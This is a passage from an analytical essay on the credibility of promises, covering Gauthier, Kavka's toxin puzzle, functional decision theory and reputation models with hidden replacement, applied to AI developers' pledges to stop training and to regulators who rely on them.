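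This limit does the most harm when nobody knows in advance how much someone will lose by keeping the assurance. Gauthier gives an example in which a farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If he receives help and returns it, he has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting 0, which averages 6.4, so an assurance looks worth giving. But if he is unlucky, returning the help leaves him with 0 instead of the 5 he would have got alone, and by Gauthier's test he shouldn't return it. He can therefore sincerely promise only to return the help if he is lucky. His neighbour gets 9 by working alone, 10 if she helps him and he returns the help, and 0 if he doesn't. His promise is worth only 8 to her on average, so she refuses, and he gets 5 instead of an average of 6.4.

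Gauthier once held that if it was rational to give an assurance, it was rational to keep it however badly things turned out. He gave up this view because it implied that people should persist in a course they could see was leading to disaster. Parfit's (2001) *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* describes such a disaster. Two people on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a disposition it was rational to acquire, the second man should keep the coconut and die. Parfit reports that Gauthier accepted this conclusion before he revised his view.

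The revised view can still justify keeping some assurances at a loss, because it also applies to policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices. Retaliation may lose it money on one occasion, even counting the effect on its reputation, while the policy as a whole leaves it better off than having none. In the same way, a promisor can rationally keep one assurance at a loss if its general practice of giving and keeping assurances has left it better off. But no policy can justify a loss greater than everything gained from the policy. Gauthier draws this conclusion about "apocalyptic" threats, which would ruin the person who carried them out, and it seems to hold equally for assurances. Keeping a promise to abandon the most valuable model a company has ever trained could easily bring a loss too large for his argument to justify.

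### The toxin puzzle and Bratman's objection

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink, and she may then change her mind. The contract forbids her to hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for not drinking.

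She would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But she knows that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and that drinking will only make her ill. Kavka concludes that she will find it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to form the intention to drink. He thinks our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

Kavka supports Gauthier's claim that someone can give a sincere assurance only if they expect to have reason to keep it. But he draws the opposite conclusion, since he thinks the woman plainly has no reason to drink. By the same reasoning, the retiring farmer cannot give a sincere assurance. Gauthier argues instead that drinking is rational because the intention is worth having. He points out that she would let someone strap her to a couch all night with a tube in her mouth if the million depended on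 it. Deciding to drink would get her the same money with less misery. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the straps would leave her no choice in the morning, while after a mere decision she could still refuse to drink.

Many people feel that the farmer should return the help but that the woman should not drink the toxin. Gauthier cannot accept both judgements, because his argument ignores that the neighbour relied on the farmer and would suffer if the farmer broke his word. People's feeling here is probably about moral duty rather than self-interest.

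The link between sincerity and reasons is also open to doubt. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* cites several philosophers, Gauthier among them, who think that people can sometimes form an intention because of the benefits of having it. Someone might, for example, choose a plan because she knows she will stick to it more firmly than to any other. A promisor might likewise expect to keep his word out of habit. His assurance would then be sincere even if keeping it turned out to be irrational, so we could not tell from his sincerity whether he had reason to keep it.

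Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, accepts that it makes sense not to reconsider every plan from scratch, because people have little time and attention for reasoning and need to be able to predict what they and others will do. But he objects that a person can control only what she does from now on. By the afternoon, the woman can no longer affect whether she gets the money, and all her reasons at that time count against drinking.

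Bratman also rejects the rule of always following one's present preferences. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman proposes a "no-regret" test instead. Someone who has resolved to stop after one glass of wine should stick to it when a second glass tempts her, because she would regret giving in. But the woman with the toxin will have nothing to regret if she pours it away. Nor will the farmer in Florida, unless he minds having broken his word. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy also rejects the claim that a rational intention makes the intended act rational.

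Bratman seems to have the stronger argument about the act itself. Gauthier says that it would be mad not to be the sort of person who drinks the toxin. He may well be right about which disposition is worth having, but that doesn't settle what someone with a free choice should do once the money is in the bank. Recipients of an assurance need to know how the promisor will reason, and a promisor who agrees with Gauthier is much safer to trust than one who agrees with Bratman, whichever of them is right.

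### How well recipients have to read the promisor

Gauthier's farmer gains from being a keeper, meaning someone disposed to keep his assurances, only because his neighbour can tell. Suppose trust is worth $G$ to a promisor and keeping the assurance costs $C$. Recipients believe a keeper with probability $r$ and a breaker with probability $f$. A keeper can expect $r(G-C)$ and a breaker $fG$, so being a keeper pays only if

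$$\frac{r}{f}>\frac{G}{G-C}$$

With $G=10$ and $C=4$, keepers do better than breakers only if recipients believe them at least 1.67 times as often. If $C$ is 9, this ratio, $r/f$, must exceed 10. If recipients can't tell keepers from breakers, $r/f$ is 1 and breakers always do better.

The formula assumes that the assurance will certainly fall due. If the trigger has only a probability $q$ of occurring, the expected cost is $qC$, and with $q=0.1$ the required ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.04. A promisor can therefore gain from being disposed to keep its assurances even if recipients are quite bad at detecting that disposition. But when the trigger is rare, recipients also have little conduct from which to judge it.

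Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces Kavka's perfect scanner with a lie detector that makes mistakes. He cites estimates that present methods classify both true and false statements correctly 70 to 80 per cent of the time, though he notes that their accuracy is hard to establish. At 70 per cent, $r$ is 0.7 and $f$ is 0.3, which gives a ratio of 2.3, and at 80 per cent the ratio is 4. Both accuracies exceed the 62.5 per cent needed to break even in the example. Yet Wapner concludes that the action that comes out best in his model is irrational. The readability condition has the same weakness, because it compares promisors before anyone has decided whether to trust them. Once a recipient has trusted the promisor, $r$ and $f$ no longer matter, and the promisor gets 10 by breaking the assurance but only 6 by keeping it.

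### Agents whose reasoning others can inspect or predict

Recipients could see exactly how a promisor would decide if its decisions came from a computer program that they could inspect. Moshe Tennenholtz, a game theorist, worked out the consequences in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player in a one-time game submits a program, and each program can read the others' text before choosing a move. Suppose two farmers must decide at the same moment whether to help each other. A farmer gains 10 points if the other helps him and loses 4 if he helps the other. Each is 4 points better off not helping, whatever the other does, so ordinary players don't help and both get 0.

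Now suppose both farmers hand in a program that helps only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Both then help, and each gets 6. A farmer who hands in anything else gets no help and at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can support a wide range of outcomes, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against hostile opponents.

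The arrangement is fragile, since one extra space in either program would stop the farmers from cooperating. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this with programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will. But two programs that never help are also in equilibrium, so letting the farmers read each other's programs makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The farmers must also be certain that the program they read is the one that will run. More importantly for Gauthier's question, a farmer can't reconsider once he has handed in his program. Because the program binds him, his success doesn't show that a promisor who remains free to choose has reason to keep its word.

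In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider whether an agent should keep a promise once it has nothing more to gain by doing so. They propose that an agent treat its choice as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results, given that other people may have used the same function to predict it. In their version of the hitchhiker case, an agent stranded in the desert needs a ride to the city, and the driver wants $1,000 on arrival. Being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. An agent that considers only what its act will cause won't pay once it is safely in the city. The driver can usually predict this and leaves the agent in the desert. An agent that follows Yudkowsky and Soares reasons that if its decision procedure led it to refuse, the driver would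 almost certainly have predicted the refusal. It therefore pays, and drivers nearly always rescue it.

Critics object that the agent is already in the city and knows it, so paying is a certain loss of $1,000. William MacAskill made a similar objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his example, an agent must either pay $100 for an empty box or take a free one that visibly contains a bomb. An extremely reliable predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to pay. Functional decision theory tells the agent to take the bomb, because agents who would do so almost never find one in the box. Defenders accept this verdict and point out that such agents do better on average. Their dispute with critics is much the same as the one between Gauthier and Bratman, over whether the success of a disposition justifies an act that is plainly harmful when the time comes.

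Another difficulty is that the agent has to consider what would have happened if a function had given an output that it doesn't give, which is like asking what would follow if 2 and 2 made 5. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no full account of such reasoning. The theory also applies only if the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. A driver who judges the hitchhiker by his accent may predict well, but she is not working through his reasoning, so her prediction doesn't depend on what he decides in the city. A regulator who trusts a developer because of its record or its staff's reputation may be in much the same position.

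### When other people make the later decision

In Gauthier's farming story, the person who gives the assurance also decides whether to keep it, but when a company's assurance is ten years old, the people who decide may never have given it. A manager can still sincerely assure a government that the company will stop training, as long as she expects her successors to stop. But they never formed her intention, so they can break the assurance without going against anything they had intended.

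Gauthier's example of the firm suggests a way round this. He asks whether a policy has left the firm better off, and a firm can outlast its officers. Successors who think in the same way would count all the trust the company has enjoyed since it gave the assurance, and might conclude that this trust justified stopping. Those who count only what happens during their own time in charge will see a loss with no matching benefit, like someone who has bought the retiring farmer's land and now hears from the neighbour that he owes a day's work.

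The managers whom recipients judge may also have left by the time the assurance is triggered. Suppose half of all managers are keepers, who would honour the assurance, and the rest are breakers. Recipients judge the present managers correctly 80 per cent of the time. Successors inherit the present managers' disposition with probability $k$, and otherwise are equally likely to be keepers or breakers. Recipients will then have believed $0.5+0.3k$ of the companies whose later managers are keepers, and $0.5-0.3k$ of those whose later managers are breakers. If a company gains $G=10$ from being believed and gives up $C=4$ of that by keeping the assurance, companies that end up with keepers do better on average than those that end up with breakers only if $k$ is above about 0.42. If $k=0$, they do worse, however well recipients judged the managers who gave the assurance.

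The arguments about inspection and prediction are also hard to apply here. A published safety policy is only a little like the text of a program, because people have to interpret it and can amend it, as the companies at Seoul reserved the right to do. Functional decision theory would give the successors a reason to stop only if recipients had worked out, years earlier, how managers in that position would reason, and a regulator who was thinking about the founders has not done that.

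Present managers can try to raise $k$ by choosing successors who regard the company's old assurances as their own, and by recording what the company received in return for each one. They have a selfish reason to do this while they still want outsiders' trust, provided that outsiders can see the effort. A regulator can check who joins the board and what they have said about the company's earlier assurances, which is easier than judging whether a manager privately intends to keep one.

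## When the promisor is replaced without notice

A regulator can look into new members of a developer's board only if it knows that the board has changed. Companies announce some changes of control, but others happen gradually while the company's name and published promises stay the same.

### Four forms of withdrawal

When a developer openly revokes a promise, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its pledge to pause, recipients can expect only what the developer would have done anyway. But they can start protecting themselves the same day.

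If a developer closes down and has no successor, nobody is left to keep a promise to do something, such as to monitor a model it has already released. A promise not to do something, such as not to train a dangerous model, survives in a sense, since a company that no longer exists can't break it. But the company's staff and computers may go to another company that never made the promise.

In a transfer, a new owner takes over the developer and keeps its name. The new owner also acquires outsiders' trust and has much the same reason to protect it as the old owner had, but its character may differ. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson 2001) models a market in which owners sometimes leave and newcomers compete to take over their reputations. A competent newcomer can do good work with effort, while an inept one can only do bad work. Competent newcomers are most likely to buy average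 reputations, which they hope to improve. Inept ones do better by buying either poor reputations or excellent ones, which they then deplete. So a recipient shouldn't assume that whoever buys a highly trusted name intends to live up to it.

Control of an organization can change without outsiders noticing. An investor may gain a veto, or the founder may stay on as chief executive while someone else makes the decisions. The organization's assurances still stand and recipients still trust them, although the people who earned that trust are no longer in charge. Mailath and Samuelson stress in their survey that the main models of replacement all depend on recipients being unable to see whether it has happened. If they could see it, they would judge the newcomer afresh.

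### A promisor who expects to leave

The prospect of replacement can weaken an assurance before anyone has left. Under the keep-or-break condition, if the trigger had a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year, a developer with a discount factor of 0.95 would give up at most about 13.8 times its yearly benefit from trust to keep its assurance. That limit assumes that the decision-maker will enjoy all the trust the decision preserves, which someone who expects to be replaced may not.

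Suppose instead that the decision belongs to a chief executive who has a 10 per cent chance of leaving each year and cares only about what happens while she is there. A payoff next year counts for her only if she stays, so her effective discount factor is $0.95\times0.9=0.855$. The most she will give up is

$$c\le\frac{0.855}{1-0.855+0.855\times0.02}\approx 5.3$$

If keeping the assurance costs 8, the company would gain by keeping it, but its chief executive will break it. An outsider who considers only what the company has to lose will therefore trust the assurance too much.

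A fixed departure date does more damage. Tadelis (2001) notes in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* that career concerns stop motivating people as they reach retirement, and examines how a market for firms' reputations affects their owners' effort. A sale gives a retiring owner a stake in the years after she leaves. If the chief executive in the example received the full value of the company's trusted position on leaving, the ceiling would return to 13.8, and if she received half, it would be about 10. Shares in the company might have a similar effect, but only if investors would notice a breach before she sold them.

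### How trust drifts when nothing happens

Replacement also affects what recipients should believe. Let $p_t$ be the probability in year $t$ that the people in charge would keep the assurance if it fell due. Each year there is a chance $\lambda$ that control passes, unseen, to new people, and a proportion $\pi$ of such people would keep it. If recipients learn nothing else during the year, their belief should become

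$$p_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)p_t+\lambda\pi$$

Repeating this for $t$ years gives

$$p_t=\pi+(1-\lambda)^t(p_0-\pi)$$

Mailath and Samuelson's survey describes an updating rule in which recipients first revise their belief about the promisor based on the latest result, then adjust it for the chance that someone new has taken over. In a year with no new result, they make only the second adjustment.

Suppose recipients are initially 90 per cent confident that the people who gave the assurance will keep it, but only 30 per cent of possible successors would do so. If the chance of replacement is 5 per cent a year and recipients hear nothing about whether it has happened, their confidence should fall to 66 per cent after ten years and 43 per cent after thirty. The original promisor's advantage over an unknown one halves in about thirteen and a half years. The table shows how this decline depends on the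 rate of replacement.

| Yearly chance of unseen replacement | Belief after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Belief drifts towards the base rate $\pi$ rather than zero, so a very old assurance, with no news since, is about as credible as the same assurance from a typical organisation in that position. If recipients distrust the promisor and start at 0.1, their belief should rise to 0.18 after ten years, because the people they had reason to distrust may have left.

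The base rate may be the hardest number to estimate. Managers often choose successors who resemble them. If half of all newcomers share their predecessors' disposition and the rest are typical, the effective rate of replacement is 2.5 per cent, and belief after ten years is 0.77 instead of 0.66. But a board might replace managers because they meant to honour a promise that had become expensive. If only one newcomer in ten would keep the assurance, belief falls to 0.58 over the same period.

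### Governments that betray trust and win it back

The drift formula leaves out any response by the promisor. *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (Phelan 2001) includes one in a model of taxation. Each year households decide whether to produce, and then the government taxes what they have made. A good government can only charge a moderate tax, while a bad one can also confiscate everything. Between years, one kind of government may replace the other without households seeing it. Producing corresponds to relying on an assurance, and confiscating corresponds to breaking it.

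If governments never changed, a patient bad government would imitate a good one forever, much like the ordinary firm in the product-choice game. Phelan shows that if everyone acts only on households' current belief about the government, any chance of change, however small, rules this out, and a bad government confiscates at random instead. It can't always behave well, because households would then trust it whatever they thought of its character, and it would lose nothing by confiscating. It also can't always confiscate, because a single year of restraint would then convince everyone that it was good, and that reputation would be valuable.

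Suppose a household's output is worth 1 and costs 0.25 to make, and the moderate tax takes half. The household gains 0.25 under that tax and loses 0.25 if the government confiscates, so it will produce if the chance of confiscation is no more than a half. Each year a bad government has a 2 per cent chance of giving way to a good one, and a good government has a 3 per cent chance of giving way to a bad one. The discount factor is 0.95. Phelan's equations then give the following recovery after a betrayal:

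| Safe years since the last confiscation | Belief that the government is good | Households that produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 48% |
| 1 | 6% | 74% |
| 2 | 13% | 88% |
| 3 | 27% | 96% |
| 4 | 53% | 100% |

In the first four of these rows, households face an even chance of confiscation, which makes them indifferent between producing and not. By the last row everyone is producing. A bad government can't gain any more trust by waiting, so it confiscates with certainty.

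If that year also passes safely, households know that the government was good. The only remaining danger is a 3 per cent chance that it has just been replaced by a bad one, which would confiscate immediately. Households cannot tell from their long experience of good government whether this has happened, and their complete trust makes betrayal so profitable for the newcomer. They are still much safer than households that have just been betrayed, which face a 50 per cent risk. The published version, Phelan (2006), likewise finds that governments that have recently betrayed households are more likely than others to do so again.

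Phelan also describes an equilibrium that avoids this cycle. After a betrayal, households refuse to produce for several years, however the government behaves in the meantime. They then all return, and a sufficiently patient bad government leaves their output alone because it fears another boycott. The threat would work in the example above, but it requires households to agree on how long to stay away. Regulators in several countries may find it hard to agree on a similar penalty for a developer.

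### Firms that work to avoid being mistaken for worse ones

Bad governments in Phelan's model sometimes imitate good ones. The competent firms in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* instead want to show customers that they aren't inept, a motive reflected in the title of a companion paper, *Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be*. Customers see only good or bad results, not effort, and they pay more if they think the firm is competent and trying.

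If the firm is never replaced, success eventually undermines this motive. Suppose high effort produces a good result two times in three, and low effort one time in three. Once customers are 99.9 per cent sure that the firm is competent and working hard, a bad result leaves their confidence only 0.15 percentage points lower than a good one would, so the firm no longer has a reason to work hard.

Mailath and Samuelson show that the problem then spreads to lower levels of reputation. If the firm will stop working once its reputation is high enough, customers will stop paying for effort at that point. A firm just below that level would gain nothing by reaching it, so it stops working too, and the same reasoning applies at each lower level. In the simplified version in their survey, where good and bad results are equally informative, the only equilibrium without randomising has the firm never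 making an effort. This assumes that customers act only on their belief about the firm and can't coordinate to punish it for bad results.

If there is also a 5 per cent chance in each period that a newcomer replaces the firm without customers noticing, and 30 per cent of newcomers are competent, even an unbroken run of good results can't raise customers' belief that the firm is competent above about 93 per cent. At that level, a bad result lowers it to 84 per cent, so the firm always has something to lose. If the cost of effort is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm makes the effort in every period. Mailath and Samuelson acknowledge that this seems paradoxical, since the firm can benefit from its customers' constant fear that an incompetent newcomer has replaced it.

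Many developers probably want both to look like the most principled companies and to look unlike the most reckless ones. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Reputation in Markets* note that the distinction between imitating good types and standing apart from bad ones no longer holds when there are more than two types.

### How long replacement can keep a reputation alive

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved the result discussed earlier, that an ordinary promisor eventually loses its reputation if its character is fixed and recipients see only noisy signs of its conduct. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, allowed the promisor to be replaced without recipients noticing. Each replacement might be a commitment type, so recipients can never rule out that they face one, even after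 a long run of bad conduct. If the yearly chance of replacement is 5 per cent and 30 per cent of replacements are commitment types, recipients must always put the chance that they now face one at 1.5 per cent or more. A patient promisor can rebuild its reputation from that minimum.

For the product-choice game with visible effort, their lower limit on an ordinary firm's average payoff, after any history at all, works out as

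$$2-\frac{2}{\log 2}\left[(1-\delta)\log\frac{1}{\lambda\pi}+\log\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the cost of rebuilding a reputation from its lowest point. The second is a continuing cost, because customers must always allow for the possibility that someone new has taken over. With $\lambda=0.05$ and $\pi=0.3$, the guarantee is 1.25 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 1.73 at 0.99, compared with 1 for a firm that nobody trusts.

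Replacement can also be too rare to help. If its chance is one in a million and the discount factor is 0.95, the formula guarantees the firm nothing, because customers may become so sure of the firm's bad character that rebuilding their trust would take too long. The guarantee approaches the full 2 only if replacement becomes rare and the firm's patience grows fast enough to make rebuilding trust worthwhile.

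Wiseman (2006), in *Reputation and Impermanent Types*, reaches a less encouraging conclusion in a version of the chain-store game. The store may be a tough type that always fights competitors or a weak type that would rather accommodate them, and it can change from one to the other. In a long series of markets, competitors alternate between periods of staying away and periods of entering. If the series never ends, there is an equilibrium in which even a very patient store earns less than it would if it could commit to fighting. Wiseman suggests that a reputation for toughness "must be renewed occasionally".

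He also finds that a store can't sustain any reputation for toughness unless its type persists long enough. Persistence matters for assurances too. Suppose a developer passes a test that proves its present managers would keep their word, and recipients will rely on its assurance as long as they think the managers in charge are at least 50 per cent likely to do so. If any replacement managers would have a 30 per cent chance of keeping their word, recipients will still rely on the assurance ten years after the test only if the yearly chance of replacement is below about 12 per cent. If the event that triggers a test has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, tests come fifty years apart on average. For the effect of one test to last that long, the yearly chance of replacement must be below about 2.5 per cent.

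### Why replacement can weaken an old promise and support a current one

In the drift formula, replacement erodes trust, while in these models it helps to sustain good conduct. The two results are compatible because the formula describes years in which recipients learn nothing, whereas in the models they regularly see some of the promisor's conduct. In both, recipients' trust drifts towards the base rate. When they are watching, this drift keeps them from becoming so confident that new evidence no longer matters, so a promisor that wants their trust has to keep earning it. When there is no evidence, the drift only makes them less confident.

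Suppose a developer publishes safety tests every year and has also promised to stop training if its safeguards fall short. If outsiders worry that control of the developer may have changed, it has a reason to run this year's tests properly, because careless tests would look like a sign of new management. Outsiders have much less reason to rely on the promise to stop. Running tests is a small sacrifice compared with abandoning a valuable model, so managers who would never stop training may still run the tests well.

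Frequent replacement also shortens the time horizon of the people in charge, as it did for the chief executive. In the competent firm example, the highest cost of effort at which the survey's condition ensures good work more than doubles as the chance of replacement rises from 5 to 25 per cent per period. At 50 per cent, it is about a third lower than at 25 per cent, because the firm is too unlikely to still be there to benefit from the customers it has impressed.

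### When recipients can choose to replace the promisor

Recipients in all these models have to accept whoever takes over. *Replacement and Reputation* considers voters who see only noisy measures of an incumbent politician's past results and can replace him with a newcomer at little or no loss to themselves. Good politicians always work hard, while opportunists want to stay in office but dislike effort. Each voter considers only the present period.

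The outcome depends on whether the threat of dismissal is strong enough to make an opportunist work all the time. Suppose the effort of working offsets half of what he gains from office in each period, and results correctly indicate his effort 80 per cent of the time. The threat is then strong enough if his discount factor is at least 0.71. If results correctly indicate his effort only 60 per cent of the time, no discount factor is high enough.

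When the threat is strong enough, there is an equilibrium in which every incumbent always works, but there are others in which shirking never permanently stops. In these, voters sometimes dismiss an incumbent whose record makes him more likely than a newcomer to be good. They do so because they expect that an opportunist in his position would be much more likely to shirk than a new opportunist. Good politicians also lose office this way, so voters never settle on one.

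When the threat is too weak, no equilibrium has constant effort from the start, but in every equilibrium voters still eventually find a good politician and keep him permanently. Newcomers are unreliable enough that voters keep anyone with a strong record, and every opportunist eventually produces results bad enough to be replaced. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes.

*Replacement and Reputation* extends the argument to civil servants whose political superiors change, and warns that frequent dismissals can become self-fulfilling and destroy the incentive to perform well. If officials in a government office that oversees AI expect the next administration to dismiss them however well they have done, they have little reason to protect the office's reputation for keeping its promises.

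Some overseers and recipients of AI assurances have a power like the voters', since a company's board can dismiss its executives and a government can change suppliers. But whether the voters eventually succeed depends on results showing whether the incumbent is doing what they want, and on good politicians staying good. A board whose executives have never faced the conditions under which they promised to stop training can learn little from their results about whether they would stop. If it judges them by the success of their models, it may keep the ones least willing to stop.

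## When the promisor has stopped paying attention, and what a renewal adds

Having executives who are willing to stop training doesn't help a board if none of them notices when it is time to stop. Suppose a developer promised years ago to halt training if a model scored above a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities. A new model passes that level, and an engineer files the result. The colleague who used to check results against the promise left three years earlier and nobody took over the job, so training continues and the developer breaks its promise without meaning to.

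### Why reputation models miss lapses

In reputation models, the promisor always knows its own situation, including when a promise has fallen due, and then chooses what to do, though recipients may see only noisy signs of what it did. Commitment types don't choose, but they can't forget either. Mailath and Samuelson describe one that "invariably and necessarily" makes a high effort.

The keep-or-break condition shows how much this leaves out. In the earlier example, a developer that gains $b=1$ a year from trust, has a discount factor of $\delta=0.95$ and faces a trigger with probability $q=0.02$ a year will give up at most about 13.8 to keep its word. Now suppose it notices the trigger only with probability $a$, and loses all trust if it misses one. If keeping the assurance costs $c$, the value of its position becomes

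$$V=b-qac+\delta(1-q+qa)V$$

When the developer does notice a trigger, it still keeps its word as long as $c\le\delta V$. Solving for $c$ gives the same ceiling of 13.8 as before, whatever the value of $a$. At the ceiling the developer is indifferent between keeping its word and losing outsiders' trust, so how often it misses a trigger doesn't affect the ceiling. An analyst who looked only at incentives would therefore reach the same verdict on a developer that notices every trigger and one that misses three in ten.

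Reputation can still give a developer some reason to stay alert. Noticing a trigger is worth $\delta V-c$ to the developer, which is the value of the trust it saves minus the cost of keeping the promise. Raising the chance of noticing from 0.7 to 0.95 for one year is worth between 5 and 6 per cent of a year's benefit from trust if $c$ is 5, but about half of one per cent if $c$ is 13. So the more a promise would cost to keep, the less reason the developer has to watch for its trigger. When the cost is above the ceiling, managers gain nothing by noticing the trigger and might prefer to be able to say that they forgot. If they cut the monitoring budget for that reason, their decision is already close to a breach, although the failure years later is a lapse by the people then in charge.

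*Star Ratings and the Incentives of Mutual Funds* models something like attention. In its model, a fund can pay to become informed, but may be uninformed again by the next period. Investors can't see whether a fund is informed, so how much they invest depends on its reputation, meaning their belief that it is currently informed. A fund that has lost its information attracts as much money today as an informed one with the same reputation. A developer that has stopped watching for its trigger can similarly keep outsiders' trust.

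It isn't clear whether a good reputation makes a company more careful. Rhee's *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?* sets out two opposing theories about product defects. In one, firms with poor reputations are more likely than firms with good ones to pay attention to possible defects, and in the other they are less likely.

### Credibility as a chain of probabilities

A developer will keep a standing assurance only if the assurance is still in force ($F$), someone notices the trigger ($N$), the company is able to act ($A$), and the people in charge are willing to ($W$). Its credibility is therefore

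$$P(F)\times P(N\mid F)\times P(A\mid F,N)\times P(W\mid F,N,A)$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The assurance may no longer be in force because the company replaced it with a vaguer policy. The company may be unable to act because it has already released the model and others have copies.

If the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, the credibility of the assurance is about 0.45. Raising the chance of noticing from 0.7 to 0.95 increases it to about 0.62. Raising only the managers' willingness, from 0.8 to certainty, increases it to just 0.57. Even if a recipient had somehow established that these managers were commitment types, the assurance would still fail more than four times in ten.

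Estimating the four numbers separately can easily give the wrong credibility. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and they notice triggers 90 per cent of the time and are willing to act 95 per cent of the time, while the careless half have figures of 50 and 65 per cent. The averages are 0.7 and 0.8, as before. But the developers that notice are mostly the careful ones, so willingness among them is 0.84, and credibility is about 0.48. Separate estimates could also make credibility look too high, if some companies watch for the trigger mainly to find a way round the promise in time.

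### How attention wears out

The chance of noticing tends to fall as an assurance ages. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) offers one way to describe this. In its model, a firm can invest in product quality or let it run down, and the firm's reputation is the market's belief about that quality. Quality stays the same until a random shock, after which it is high with a probability equal to the firm's level of investment when the shock arrives.

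Attention probably behaves in much the same way. Once a company has assigned someone to watch for a trigger, the watch continues until a resignation or reorganisation disrupts it. It survives the disruption only if the company is still making an effort. If the company has stopped making an effort and disruptions occur at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance that someone is still watching after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. With $\lambda=0.07$, that chance is 70 per cent after five years and 25 per cent after twenty.

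Because quality lasts, a firm in this model has reason to invest even if customers expect it to slacken later, unlike the competent firms discussed earlier, whose effort could collapse once customers expected them to slacken at the highest reputation. But how hard the firm works, and when, depends on how customers learn about its quality. In a January 2010 working version of the paper, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn compare two extreme cases. In the first, customers learn from occasional successes that only a high-quality firm can achieve. A success raises the firm's reputation to the maximum, so firms with low reputations have the most to gain and work hardest, while firms with the highest reputations slacken. In the second, customers learn from breakdowns that only a low-quality firm can suffer, so highly regarded firms have the most to lose and work hardest. A firm that has had a breakdown may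 give up, because customers no longer expect it to try and nothing it does will change their minds. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu that fits this pattern. Sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and more likely to leave.

An assurance with a rare trigger resembles the case of breakdowns, since outsiders usually discover that a developer has stopped paying attention only when it misses the trigger. Let $r$ be the interest rate and $\mu$ the yearly rate at which inattention comes to light. If a developer loses all trust for good once that happens, the most that a fully trusted developer will spend on attention, as a share $c$ of what trust is worth to it each year, satisfies

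$$c=\frac{\lambda}{r+\lambda+\mu}\times\frac{\mu(1-c)}{r}$$

With $r=0.05$, $\lambda=0.07$ and a trigger about once in fifty years, $c$ is 17 per cent. If surprise drills with published results would expose inattention about once in five years, $c$ rises to 47 per cent. Both figures would be lower if they included the cost of keeping the promise.

### Recipients who don't look back far enough

Recipients can also stop paying attention. In *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu 2011), customers must pay to find out what a firm did in the past, and they buy records of only a limited number of periods. An opportunistic firm builds up a clean record until it is longer than any customer will check, then exploits the customers who trust it most. After that, it starts building a clean record again. In an earlier version with the same title (Liu 2006), customers also vary at random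 how much they check.

Mailath and Samuelson work through a simple case of this in the product-choice game. Each customer sees only what the firm did in the previous period, and at least half of all firms are commitment types that always make a high effort. If an ordinary firm made a high effort last period, the next customer trusts it and the firm cheats her. The following customer sees this and buys the customised product less than half the time (47 per cent with a discount factor of 0.95). The firm then makes a high effort with probability one half in each period until it has a good record to exploit again.

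In the long run, this firm makes a low effort in two periods out of three. Yet whenever its record is clean, its position is worth 2, exactly what it would earn by committing to high effort forever. If half of all firms are commitment types, a clean record raises the chance that customers face one from 50 to 75 per cent, but every ordinary firm with a clean record is about to cheat.

Exploitation is slower when records are longer. In *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) let customers see only the last several periods, so a breach eventually drops out of view. Customers who can still see the breach know that the firm is opportunistic, yet they trust it more and more as the breach recedes. This trust is profitable for them because the firm has reason to behave while it rebuilds its record. Later customers, who can no longer see the breach, bear the losses.

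A regulator with high staff turnover could easily end up in this position. Suppose its reviews of developers go back only five years. Officials who remember an older breach may not raise it because the developer now seems cooperative, and their replacements will receive a file that doesn't show it. If the event that triggers a developer's commitment rarely occurs, the developer can clear its record even more easily, by waiting until the breach is too old to be reviewed.

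Very short records can still do some good. Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, model people who each act only twice, once when young and once when old, with a different partner each time. The only record is a mark that a young person gets for exploiting a cooperative partner, which the next partner can see. Honest people cooperate with anyone who has no mark. The others are self-interested and always defect when old, because they will have no more partners.

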